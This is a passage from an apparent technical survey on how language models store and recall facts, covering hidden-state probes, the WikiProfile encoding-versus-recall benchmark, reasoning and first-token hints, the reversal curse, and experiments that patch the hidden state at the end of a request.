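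The plausibility objection is harder to answer. The wrong answers come from the model's own samples, so most of them should already be plausible, and the probe has to find the correct answer among them. But a language model's hidden state may contain information about whether an unfamiliar name sounds Finnish, which a text classifier that knows nothing about the name can't judge. The comparison with text classifiers therefore can't separate knowledge of a particular author from knowledge of what such authors tend to be called.

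The Volvo example has a similar weakness. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the full reference answer, but this question contains "Volvo", and its reference answer is "Volvo Buses". The probe may have scored some answers higher partly because they repeat a word from the question.

A better control would hold the suspected shortcut fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this in a different setting. Its probes predict whether copying a state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes did better than these controls in every case reported in the main text. An equivalent control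 for book authors would compare the correct author only with writers of the same nationality and period.

The comparison between internal and external scores is also uneven. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training, so some of the 40% gap may come from training. The definition also requires the internal score to beat *every* possible external one, and the researchers could test only three.

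### Probes on other kinds of question

If a model's hidden states marked correct answers in the same way across questions, a probe trained on one set of questions should work on others. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this with four models and ten datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and the sentiment of film reviews. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unlike K, this measure compares answers to different questions, so a probe can do well by detecting which questions are difficult for the model.

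The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On general-knowledge questions to Mistral 7B, the probe scored 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best method based on output probabilities scored 0.75.

Probes did much worse on datasets they hadn't trained on. Most still did better than chance, but rarely better than the model's output probabilities, which need no probe. The main exceptions were datasets that call for similar skills. Probes trained on one of the three sets of factual questions transferred to the others to some extent, which is encouraging for factual lookups. But Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations, so an auditor who wants to use it for chemical formulas or court rulings would have to test it again.

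### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model may have enough information to recognise a correct answer but not enough to produce it. If a hidden state contains only an author's nationality and century, a probe can use those facts to reject many wrong names. But they don't identify the author, so the model could generate the name only by luck.

In normal use, nobody can supply the correct answer, so the probe has to choose among answers that the model has generated. Orgad and colleagues tried this with 30 answers per question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question, including those on which the model usually repeated the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the correct one. Gekhman and colleagues did the same with 1,000 samples, with these accuracies over all questions:

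| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| By the probe, from the samples | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| By the probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

Gemma has the largest gap between internal and external knowledge, at 57%, but the probe improves its answers by only one percentage point. A correct answer was among Gemma's samples for about half of the questions, and the probe picked it less than half of the time. Adding the reference answer to the candidates helps all three models considerably, but this requires already having the answer. Without it, every candidate is wrong for more than half of the questions, and the probe still ranks one of them first.

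Linear relation decoding comes closer to a real lookup because it returns an answer without needing a list of candidates. So far, when GPT-J generates a false answer, the method has recovered the correct one only for facts that GPT-J generates correctly with other prompts. The probe has identified correct answers that did not appear in 1,000 samples, but only when someone supplied them as candidates.

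## Encoding and recall: facts a model can complete but not answer

Calderon and colleagues test a model's behaviour, rather than its hidden states, to find facts it has stored but doesn't state. They check whether the model can finish a passage that states a fact, and then whether it can answer questions about the fact. Leading models pass the first test for nearly all the facts in the study but often fail the second. So a wrong answer often doesn't mean the fact is missing, although part of the gap in results comes from differences between the tests.

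### How a fact counts as encoded or known

A fact in this study links a subject, which the source text mentions first, to an object, which it mentions later. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. The model responds to each question eight times, and another language model marks the responses. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct responses ÷ (correct responses + incorrect responses)

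Responses that the grader can't clearly mark as right or wrong don't count. Three correct, one incorrect and four unclear responses give a grade of 3/4, or 0.75. The two definitions are then

encoded: ∃q ∈ E, g(q) > 0.5

known: ∀q ∈ Q, g(q) > 0.5

Both tasks in the set E give the model the source text up to where the object appears. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a direct question that replaces the unfinished sentence. The set Q contains two direct and two reverse questions, all asked without the passage. In each direction, one question stays close to the source's wording and the other uses everyday language. The symbol ∃ means passing one task is enough, while ∀ means the model must answer all four questions correctly.

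In the encoding tasks, the model has to respond immediately, because with time to reason it might work out the answer from other facts. The researchers ask the questions in Q both with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
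| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

(Facts that a model knows without reasoning but doesn't encode made up less than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers left them out.)

One of their examples is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. Suppose a model gets these results, which are invented:

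| Task | Correct out of 8, without reasoning | Correct out of 8, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue an article about Oasis where it is about to name the club | 7 | – |
| The same article, ending in a question | 8 | – |
| "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | 7 | 8 |
| The same question in other words | 6 | 8 |
| "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | 1 | 7 |
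| The same question in other words | 0 | 5 |

The model encodes the fact, since either of the first two rows would be enough to show this. Without reasoning, it fails the reverse questions, so it doesn't count as knowing the fact, even though it usually names the right club. With reasoning, it passes all four questions, so the profile is recall with thinking. If the last number were 4 instead of 5, the grade would be exactly 0.5, which is too low, so the profile would be recall failure.

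If the model had passed all four questions without reasoning, its profile would be direct recall. If it had failed both encoding tasks but passed all four questions with reasoning, its profile would be inference without encoding. The model might then have worked out the answer from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. If it had failed everything, its profile would be encoding failure.

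### Results for 13 models

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten tasks each: the six above and a multiple-choice version of each of the four questions. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI with and without reasoning, which produced about 4.5 million responses. The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which divides direct recall by the share of facts encoded:

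| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
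| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all facts despite encoding them. With reasoning, this share falls to 11–12%. GPT-5.2 does worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table, so a newer model doesn't necessarily store or recall more. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the summary that Calderon and colleagues published in August 2026 covers only the original 13.

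Larger Gemma 3 models are much better both at encoding facts and at recalling the facts they encode. From the 1B model to the 27B model, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% of all facts, and direct recall rises from 6% to 47% of encoded facts. The researchers conclude that making models larger improves encoding more than recall, and recall failures do rise from 13% to 32% of all facts. But a model that encodes more facts also has more facts that it can fail to recall.

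Rarity affects recall more than encoding, at least in leading models. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of popular facts, taken from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 94.5% of rare facts, taken from the least viewed fifth, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. The encoding gap is much larger in small models such as Gemma 3 4B, so the older explanation that models lack the capacity for rare facts may still be right for them.

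The direction of a question also affects recall. Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 answers 82.9% correctly when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. Changing a question's wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Jang and colleagues found that changing a sentence to a list item made recall fail completely, but that is a much larger change than the one in WikiProfile, where both wordings are questions.

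### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model could pass an encoding task by guessing, because the passage provides a lot of context (the median length is 100 words). Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing objects that are hard to guess. For example, their instructions rule out "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". About 12,000 of 33,700 candidate objects passed the checks. The model must also be right in more than half of its graded responses, so one lucky guess isn't enough. Leading models still encode nearly all facts when this threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

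Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14% of the facts, so most passages don't reveal the answer. But larger models are better at guessing, and some of Gemini 3 Pro's 98% could be educated guesses that it makes consistently. One way to measure this would be to use passages about events after a model's training ended, because every correct completion would have to be a guess.

Part of the gap arises because encoding requires passing only one of two tasks, while recall requires answering all four questions correctly. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any task, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It passes at least one encoding task with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, but answers all four questions correctly with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The recall gap is 55 points even though the tasks are equally hard. Real results are not independent, which makes the effect smaller. Still,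 GPT-5 directly recalls about 65% of its encoded facts under the full definition and 83% if we count only direct questions. It therefore gives the right answer in one direction for about half of the encoded facts it fails to recall directly.

Both encoding tasks also test only the direction from subject to object, since a passage that leads up to the subject would often contain the answer. A model that has learned to get from Oasis to the Boardwalk, but not back, therefore counts as encoding the fact, and its failure on the reverse questions counts as a recall failure. If models store the two directions separately, as Meng and colleagues believe, the reverse association may be missing.

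Calderon and colleagues reject this explanation because of the multiple-choice results. When models choose from four answers, reverse questions are no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they are easier. They conclude that models have the association in both directions and that the "reversal curse", models' known difficulty with reverse questions, is a failure of recall. But multiple choice measures recognition, and a model given four bands can check whether each one leads to the Boardwalk, which requires only the association from Oasis to the club.

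Models can also do well on multiple choice by picking the option that fits best. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions, each with four words to choose from. When the researchers replaced the correct word with a wrong one that was compatible with the definition, the models chose the replacement 28–41% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the correct word was available, the models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the replacement. This suggests that they recognised many words, but a correct choice on a single item is weak evidence that a model knows the word.

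*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. If so, the weights that let a model finish an article about Oasis may not be the ones it needs to answer a question, and training may never have put the fact into the second set. The fact would still be "encoded" as Calderon and colleagues define the term, because the model produces it in one context. But the phrase "lost keys" in their paper's title suggests that each fact has one place in the model, which some requests reach and others don't, and that would be the wrong image for some of the failures.

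### Hidden knowledge or a missing context?

Calderon and colleagues also suggest another explanation for the *Inside-Out* results, in which a probe gave the top rank to correct answers that the model never generated. The model may encode these facts but recall them only in certain contexts, so a suitable prompt would bring them out without a probe.

Both explanations could be right for different facts. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show whether the same facts pass both tests. To find out, researchers could take the questions where the probe succeeds but sampling fails, and give the model the Wikipedia text leading up to each answer. If the model completes most of the passages correctly, the probe has mainly found facts that ordinary prompting can reach. If it doesn't, the probe has either found something that the encoding tasks miss or picked out correct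 answers that the model doesn't have enough information to produce.

An auditor can use the behavioural method to check whether a model has learned a particular fact, but not to discover what else it has learned. The method requires someone to supply a passage that leads up to the fact, and the grader needs the correct answer.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning helps models recall many facts that they fail to recall directly. In models trained to reason, it recovers 40–65% of the facts that the model encodes but fails to recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts it doesn't encode. Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gains 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gains 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

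Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why reasoning helps. It could make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it could help the model retrieve a fact it has stored. The first explanation doesn't fit models trained to reason, which become more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their responses. It may explain the gains of Gemma 3 models, which reason only because they are prompted to and become less consistent. The researchers favour retrieval because the facts are simple and reasoning helps much more with encoded ones. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out inference, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

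Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning helps with such simple questions. They tested three models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, using two sets of questions, and counted the questions that each model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning increased this number for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. It didn't help more with questions labelled as complex than with simple ones, so breaking a problem into steps is probably not the main reason it helps.

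One mechanism is extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length matters as well as the switch to reasoning mode. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler lowered accuracy on the first set, and no amount of filler fully matched real reasoning.

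The other mechanism is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This worked considerably better than meaningless text of similar length. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings from its own reasoning, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text instead.

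A list of nine kings resembles the beginning of a passage in an encoding task, except that the model wrote it. This supports the idea that some facts need a familiar context. It also makes retrieval harder to distinguish from inference, because the model may have stored the order of the kings without a direct link between "tenth king of Nepal" and "Birendra". A search of the weights for that link could then find nothing, even though the model can answer the question.

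A model can recall false facts while reasoning, and its final answer is then more likely to be wrong. When all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time on the first set of questions and 71.1% on the second. When at least one was false, these figures fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to errors in both the recalled facts and the final answer, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question.

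Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve it. A model that fails to recall a fact in WikiProfile with its usual reasoning might therefore still recover it with better reasoning.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

A much smaller hint can also bring out answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) begin the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so the hint never contained the whole answer.

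The hint corrected between 22% and 49% of the models' errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong, but every model gained more than three times as many correct answers as it lost. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than longer hints corrected in addition. A random first token reduced accuracy by an average of 23 points, and a plausible but wrong one also reduced it, so the gain doesn't come just from starting the response for the model.

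One objection is that the first token is a clue. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris after hearing that it begins with "P". Xia and colleagues face the same problem when they test whether models can name a word from its definition. In English, after a model had failed 21 times to name a word, giving it the first letter raised its success rate by 50 percentage points over trying again without the letter. They say their controls can't show whether the model retrieved the word or searched for one that fit both the definition and the letter.

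Sok and colleagues address the objection with what they call a crossed-cue control. They pair questions that have the same type of answer, such as a city, and start the answer to each question once with its own first token and once with its partner's. If the answers are Paris and London, each question gets "P" once and "L" once. Every token is therefore the right start for one question and the wrong start for the other, so tokens that are easy to continue whatever the question don't distort the comparison. The researchers used only questions whose correct first token was not among the model's own likely first tokens. For the main results, they also required the model's original probabilities for the two tokens to be within a factor of about 2.7 of each other.

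If the token worked only as a clue, the model should continue equally confidently after either start. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured particular tokens as it continued:

| Model | Answer changed after correct start | Answer changed after wrong start | More confident after correct start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
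| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

Models change their original answer about as often after a wrong start as after a correct one, so a changed answer is weak evidence of knowledge. The evidence for recognition is in the last column, where chance would give 50%. If a model recognised the correct start for a share r of the questions and was otherwise equally likely to favour either, the figure would be r + (1 − r)/2. On that assumption, the results correspond to recognition in about a fifth to a third of the questions. Some of this recognition may not be knowledge of the answer, because the model could be responding to how plausible a name sounds, as the probe in *Inside-Out* might.

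Sok and colleagues offer further evidence that the corrected answers were encoded. Of the errors that the first token corrects in Llama 3.1 8B, the model can also avoid 77% by reasoning, meaning that at least one of 16 attempts is right. Sok and colleagues mistakenly treat this as Calderon and colleagues' criterion for an encoded fact. Calderon and colleagues test encoding without reasoning, because a model that reasons can reach an answer by inference or an educated guess. The overlap shows that the model can often reach these answers in another way, which is weaker evidence than showing that it can complete a passage containing them.

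In a real lookup, nobody can supply the correct first token. The researchers therefore had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and pick the result it scored highest. A correct answer was among the results for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the correct one. The search gained only about as much as beam search, a standard method that tracks several likely answers at once.

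## Retrieval: why a learned fact answers some requests and not others

When a commercial model can complete a passage about a fact but can't answer a question about it, the cause is hard to find because outsiders can rarely check which texts it learned the fact from. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and writing the training text themselves. They can then train a model on each fact in only one wording or one direction, and test it on the others.

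### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. The sentences gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order, and only the first contained the name. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it how to answer, and tested it on questions about the other half.

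The model had memorised the biographies. It predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and more than half of those correct answers were birth dates. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Changing the training text made a big difference:

| Training text | Accuracy on test questions |
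| --- | --- |
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, same order of sentences | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, mixed with the questions from the start | 86.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on each model's hidden states at six points in each biography, just before each attribute. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the employer probe was about 2% accurate at every point until the last word before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model that had seen five varied biographies per person, the employer probe was close to 100% accurate from the first point onward, before the model had read any of the attributes.

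So the first model had learned to predict the employer from all the text before it, and not from the name. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, and this method works for that. The data has 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so those two attributes can identify almost anyone among 100,000 people, but a question about the employer contains neither. The model did get some birth dates right, because the birth date always came straight after the name.

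Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a probe on the hidden state that the model computes from a name alone. Its accuracy closely followed the accuracy on questions. A lookup that starts from the person's name would therefore probably find no employer in the first model, just as a question doesn't. That would be a correct reading of the name, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks the fact, because the model can still recite it. (When the researchers write that knowledge is stored on a name, they mean the hidden state at the name, and their probes don't show which weights produce it.)

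Whether a model links a fact to a name can depend on text about other people. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left the original people's biographies unchanged. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%.

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling et al., 2025) found a similar advantage for mixing biographies with questions when fine-tuning existing models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Mixing raised accuracy by more than 38 percentage points over training on the biographies first and the questions second, although both methods stored the biographies. The researchers also compared the hidden state that leads to a person's job in the biography with the one that leads to it in a question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the similarity between the two states passed a threshold for 76% of people after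 mixed training, but for only 20% after two-stage training.

Zhang and colleagues call part of their evidence causal, but they compared and probed states without changing any in a running model. They also chose the directions for the comparison partly by how well these separated failed answers from successful ones, so a clear separation is less surprising than it looks.

### Facts learned in one direction

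A model that can get from a name to a fact may still be unable to get from the fact to the name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model saw each fact in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The researchers then tested it with new wordings in both orders:

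| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, opposite order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had trained on sentences that put the name before the description, and then had to produce the name from the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding other facts to the training text in both orders didn't help. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in their prompt, so the problem lies in what they learn from training.

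The researchers found a similar gap for real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs, and then asked for the child of each parent. GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated each fact in either direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem remains after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts appear rarely. Training on reversed text as well, with names left intact, helps considerably.

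Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the asymmetry with a very simple model that predicts one token from another. If x and y are the vectors for two tokens, the score of y after x is

score = xᵀΘy

where Θ is a matrix of weights. A training step on the pair (x, y) changes Θ in proportion to

x(y − ȳ)ᵀ

Here ȳ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Suppose each token has its own coordinate, so that Θ is a table with one row per input token and one column per output token. Then x is zero everywhere except at France, and the step changes only the row for France. It raises the entry for Paris in that row and lowers the others. The entry for France in the row for Paris stays the same. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for random high-dimensional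 vectors, which overlap slightly.

The tables that MAPS computes for attention heads also list "France to Paris" and "Paris to France" as separate entries. A lookup should therefore report the direction of each association. A tool that added the reverse link automatically would be reporting something it hadn't found. Berglund and colleagues point out that a traditional knowledge graph treats an identity as true both ways, and someone who thinks of a model's weights as a graph could easily do the same. If a tool finds "capital → Paris" under France, the model may still be unable to say which country Paris is the capital of, and a wrong answer to that question doesn't make the lookup false.

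*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that swapping the two names is not always a valid way to reverse a fact, because the relation may have to change too. Reversing "Tom is the parent of John" means asking whose child John is, not whether John is Tom's parent.

Transformers can learn a fact in both directions in some conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each entity a single vector instead of a name made of tokens, and standard transformers then learned to reverse new facts well. Wang and Sun suspect that, with ordinary text, a model represents an entity differently when it reads the name than when it is about to produce it.

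*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training can get a model to reverse some of the facts it learns. The researchers taught Llama 3.2 1B invented marriages in one direction, for example that Alice's husband is Bob, and added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which don't mention Bob. Given the husband, the model then named the wife correctly in about half of the cases, compared with almost none without the added sentences. Accuracy was close to 100% for one-token names and about 10% for three-token names. A model may therefore have a reverse link even if its training text never stated it.

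Even a model that answers in both directions may hold two separate associations. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words and have the model restore them. These methods produced correct reverse answers, but accuracy fell to 0% if the training never required the model to predict the name that the reverse question asks for. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which Coda-Forno and colleagues took as evidence of separate entries. The 0% result is more informative than these distances, which are weak evidence because a state that leads to "Alice" would have to differ from one that leads to "Bob" even if both drew on the same weights.

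### Separating the fact from the request

The experiment with fictional capitals by Jang and colleagues fully separates learning a fact from learning how to answer requests for it, by training the model in two stages. The biography and reversal experiments do not fully separate them. Jang and colleagues used Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and 2,000 invented countries.

In the first stage, two copies of the model learned about 1,000 of the countries. One copy saw only statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the facts in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question, a short dialogue and an instruction to name the capital. Both received the same amount of text. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on the other 1,000 countries, this time only as statements. The researchers then asked for 300 of the new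 capitals in eight forms and averaged the results over eight repetitions of the training:

| Request about a new country | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| "The capital city of X is" | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 | 0.801 |
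| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |

Neither stage included the list form, "- Capital of X:". Since the second stage was identical, the difference of 0.977 must come from what the copies had learned before they saw the new countries. The statement-only copy had learned the new facts at least as well, by every measure the researchers tried. Its accuracy on the list form stayed at 0.000 even after four times as much training on the new facts.

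The first stage doesn't need to contain true facts about capitals. When it paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy on the list form was still 0.639. When it contained only currencies, accuracy was 0.900. These two training texts differed from the five-form text in amount and format, so the scores are not exactly comparable. The model can learn how to respond to a kind of request separately from the facts it will later supply. This resembles the celebrity effect, except that Allen-Zhu and Li found a change in whether the model linked facts to names at all.

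A few examples during the second stage also helped. When the researchers wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms, accuracy on the list form rose to 0.381 for facts that appeared only as statements. When they wrote that 5% as paraphrased statements instead, accuracy was 0.003.

The end of the request affects accuracy most. Changing the list form from "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0.000 to 0.948, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start made little difference. Ending with "is" isn't enough by itself, since "X's capital is" scored only 0.039. Over 16 forms, accuracy rose with the number of final words that matched the training sentence, from 0.02 for one word to 0.97 for four.

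### Replacing the state before the answer

Jang and colleagues next tested whether the hidden state at the last token of the request, which they call the context state, causes the failure. The test uses the statement-only copy after it has learned the new facts, and its weights stay the same throughout:

1. Run the model on "The capital of X is", which it completes correctly, and save the hidden state at "is" partway through the layers.
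2. Run it on "- Capital of X:", which it fails to complete, and stop at the same depth.
3. Replace the state at the colon with the saved state.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and generate an answer.

The replacement raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.963. That alone would not prove much, because the saved state comes from a successful request about the same country and could already contain part of the answer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with states from other requests. These are the results for replacements after four layers:

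| State placed at the colon | Accuracy on the list form |
| --- | --- |
| From a request for the same capital | 0.963 |
| From a request for another country's capital | 0.951 |
| From a request for a currency | 0.946 |
| From a request for a population | 0.928 |
| From "The weather today is" | 0.734 |
| A random vector of the same length | 0.000 |

A state from a request about another country could at most supply that country's capital, not the capital of X. Yet the model answers with the capital of X in 95% of cases, so it must combine the name X, which is still in the prompt, with an association in its weights. The researchers invented the pairs, so the model can only have learned them in the second stage. The fact was already in the weights, and the original state at the colon kept the model from using it.

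In the reverse test, putting the state from the list form into "The capital of X is" lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. Replacing the state at the country's name instead of at the colon never helped, which suggests that the model's representation of the country wasn't the problem.

Most of the effect comes from a single direction. The researchers took the state at the end of "The value of X is", subtracted the state at the end of "The value of X:", and averaged the difference over many countries. Adding this vector to the state at the colon raised accuracy on the list form from 0.000 to 0.921. Neither prompt mentions capitals, and the vector is the same for all 300 countries, so it can't contain information about which capital belongs to which country. A similar vector worked for birth years, and vectors built for one kind of fact worked almost equally well for the other.

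The effect of the replacement depends on its depth. At the start of the computation, it amounts to swapping the colon for the word "is". After six layers, a state from another country's request still gives 0.701, but the one from "The weather today is" gives only 0.018. By then, the useful part of the state reflects more than the last word, and it seems to depend on the model having read a request about some entity.

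### Changing the state while the model learns

Jang and colleagues also changed the state during the second stage of training and then tested the model without any intervention. The training sentences stayed the same, for instance "The capital of X is Y." Just before Y, the researchers shifted the hidden state toward the one that a list item, label or question would produce. They calculated the shifts from other facts and chose one at random for each sentence, sometimes leaving the state alone. They then tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to calculate any of the shifts:

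| Model | No shift | Random shift | Shift toward other forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.943 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.266 | 0.332 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.482 | 0.722 | 0.993 |

Accuracy on the original statement form stayed at about 0.995 or above. Presumably the layers after the shift learned to produce Y from X when the last state resembled a list item or a question, and kept this ability after training. A model thus seems to learn a fact together with the kind of state in which it can use the fact, and that kind of state can change while the text stays the same.

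The effects are weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even when the first stage contains only statements, it answers the list form correctly 60.3% of the time. A random shift during training raises its accuracy on "The capital of X:" by 24 percentage points, and the targeted shift adds another 27. Putting the list-form state into a statement lowers its accuracy only to 55.0%, compared with 2.3% in Pythia-410M. The researchers suggest that Qwen already has other components that support such requests. If larger models have more of these components, rewording a request may rarely make them fail completely, which would fit the small effect of wording in WikiProfile.

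### What a search from the entity does not inspect

These experiments cover one kind of failure, in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters that learned invented facts from short, repetitive sentences. The replacements and added directions restore answers to requests that end in a colon, but they don't explain why "X's capital is" fails even after training on five forms. A better final state probably wouldn't help Allen-Zhu and Li's first model either, since it had never linked most attributes to the name. Pythia-410M does contain the links between countries and capitals, but Jang and colleagues didn't search its weights for them, so we don't know whether DESCRIBE or MAPS would find them.

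Even if such a lookup did find them, it couldn't show whether the model will answer a given request, because neither tool takes the state at the end of the request as an input. A lookup that reported "capital → Y" for X would be correct for both copies of Pythia-410M, although one completes the list form in 97.7% of cases and the other never does. To predict which requests will succeed, we would also need to know what state each request produces and how the later layers respond to it. In Pythia-410M, that response alone can determine whether the model answers. It works the same way for capitals as for birth years, so it isn't part of any link between a particular country and its capital.

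## Knowledge added or suppressed by later training

Further training can take away answers that a model used to give. Developers do this deliberately to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information, but the information may stay in the weights after it disappears from the answers. Further training can also add facts, which researchers can look for in the difference between the old and new weights instead of searching the whole model.

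### How unlearning works

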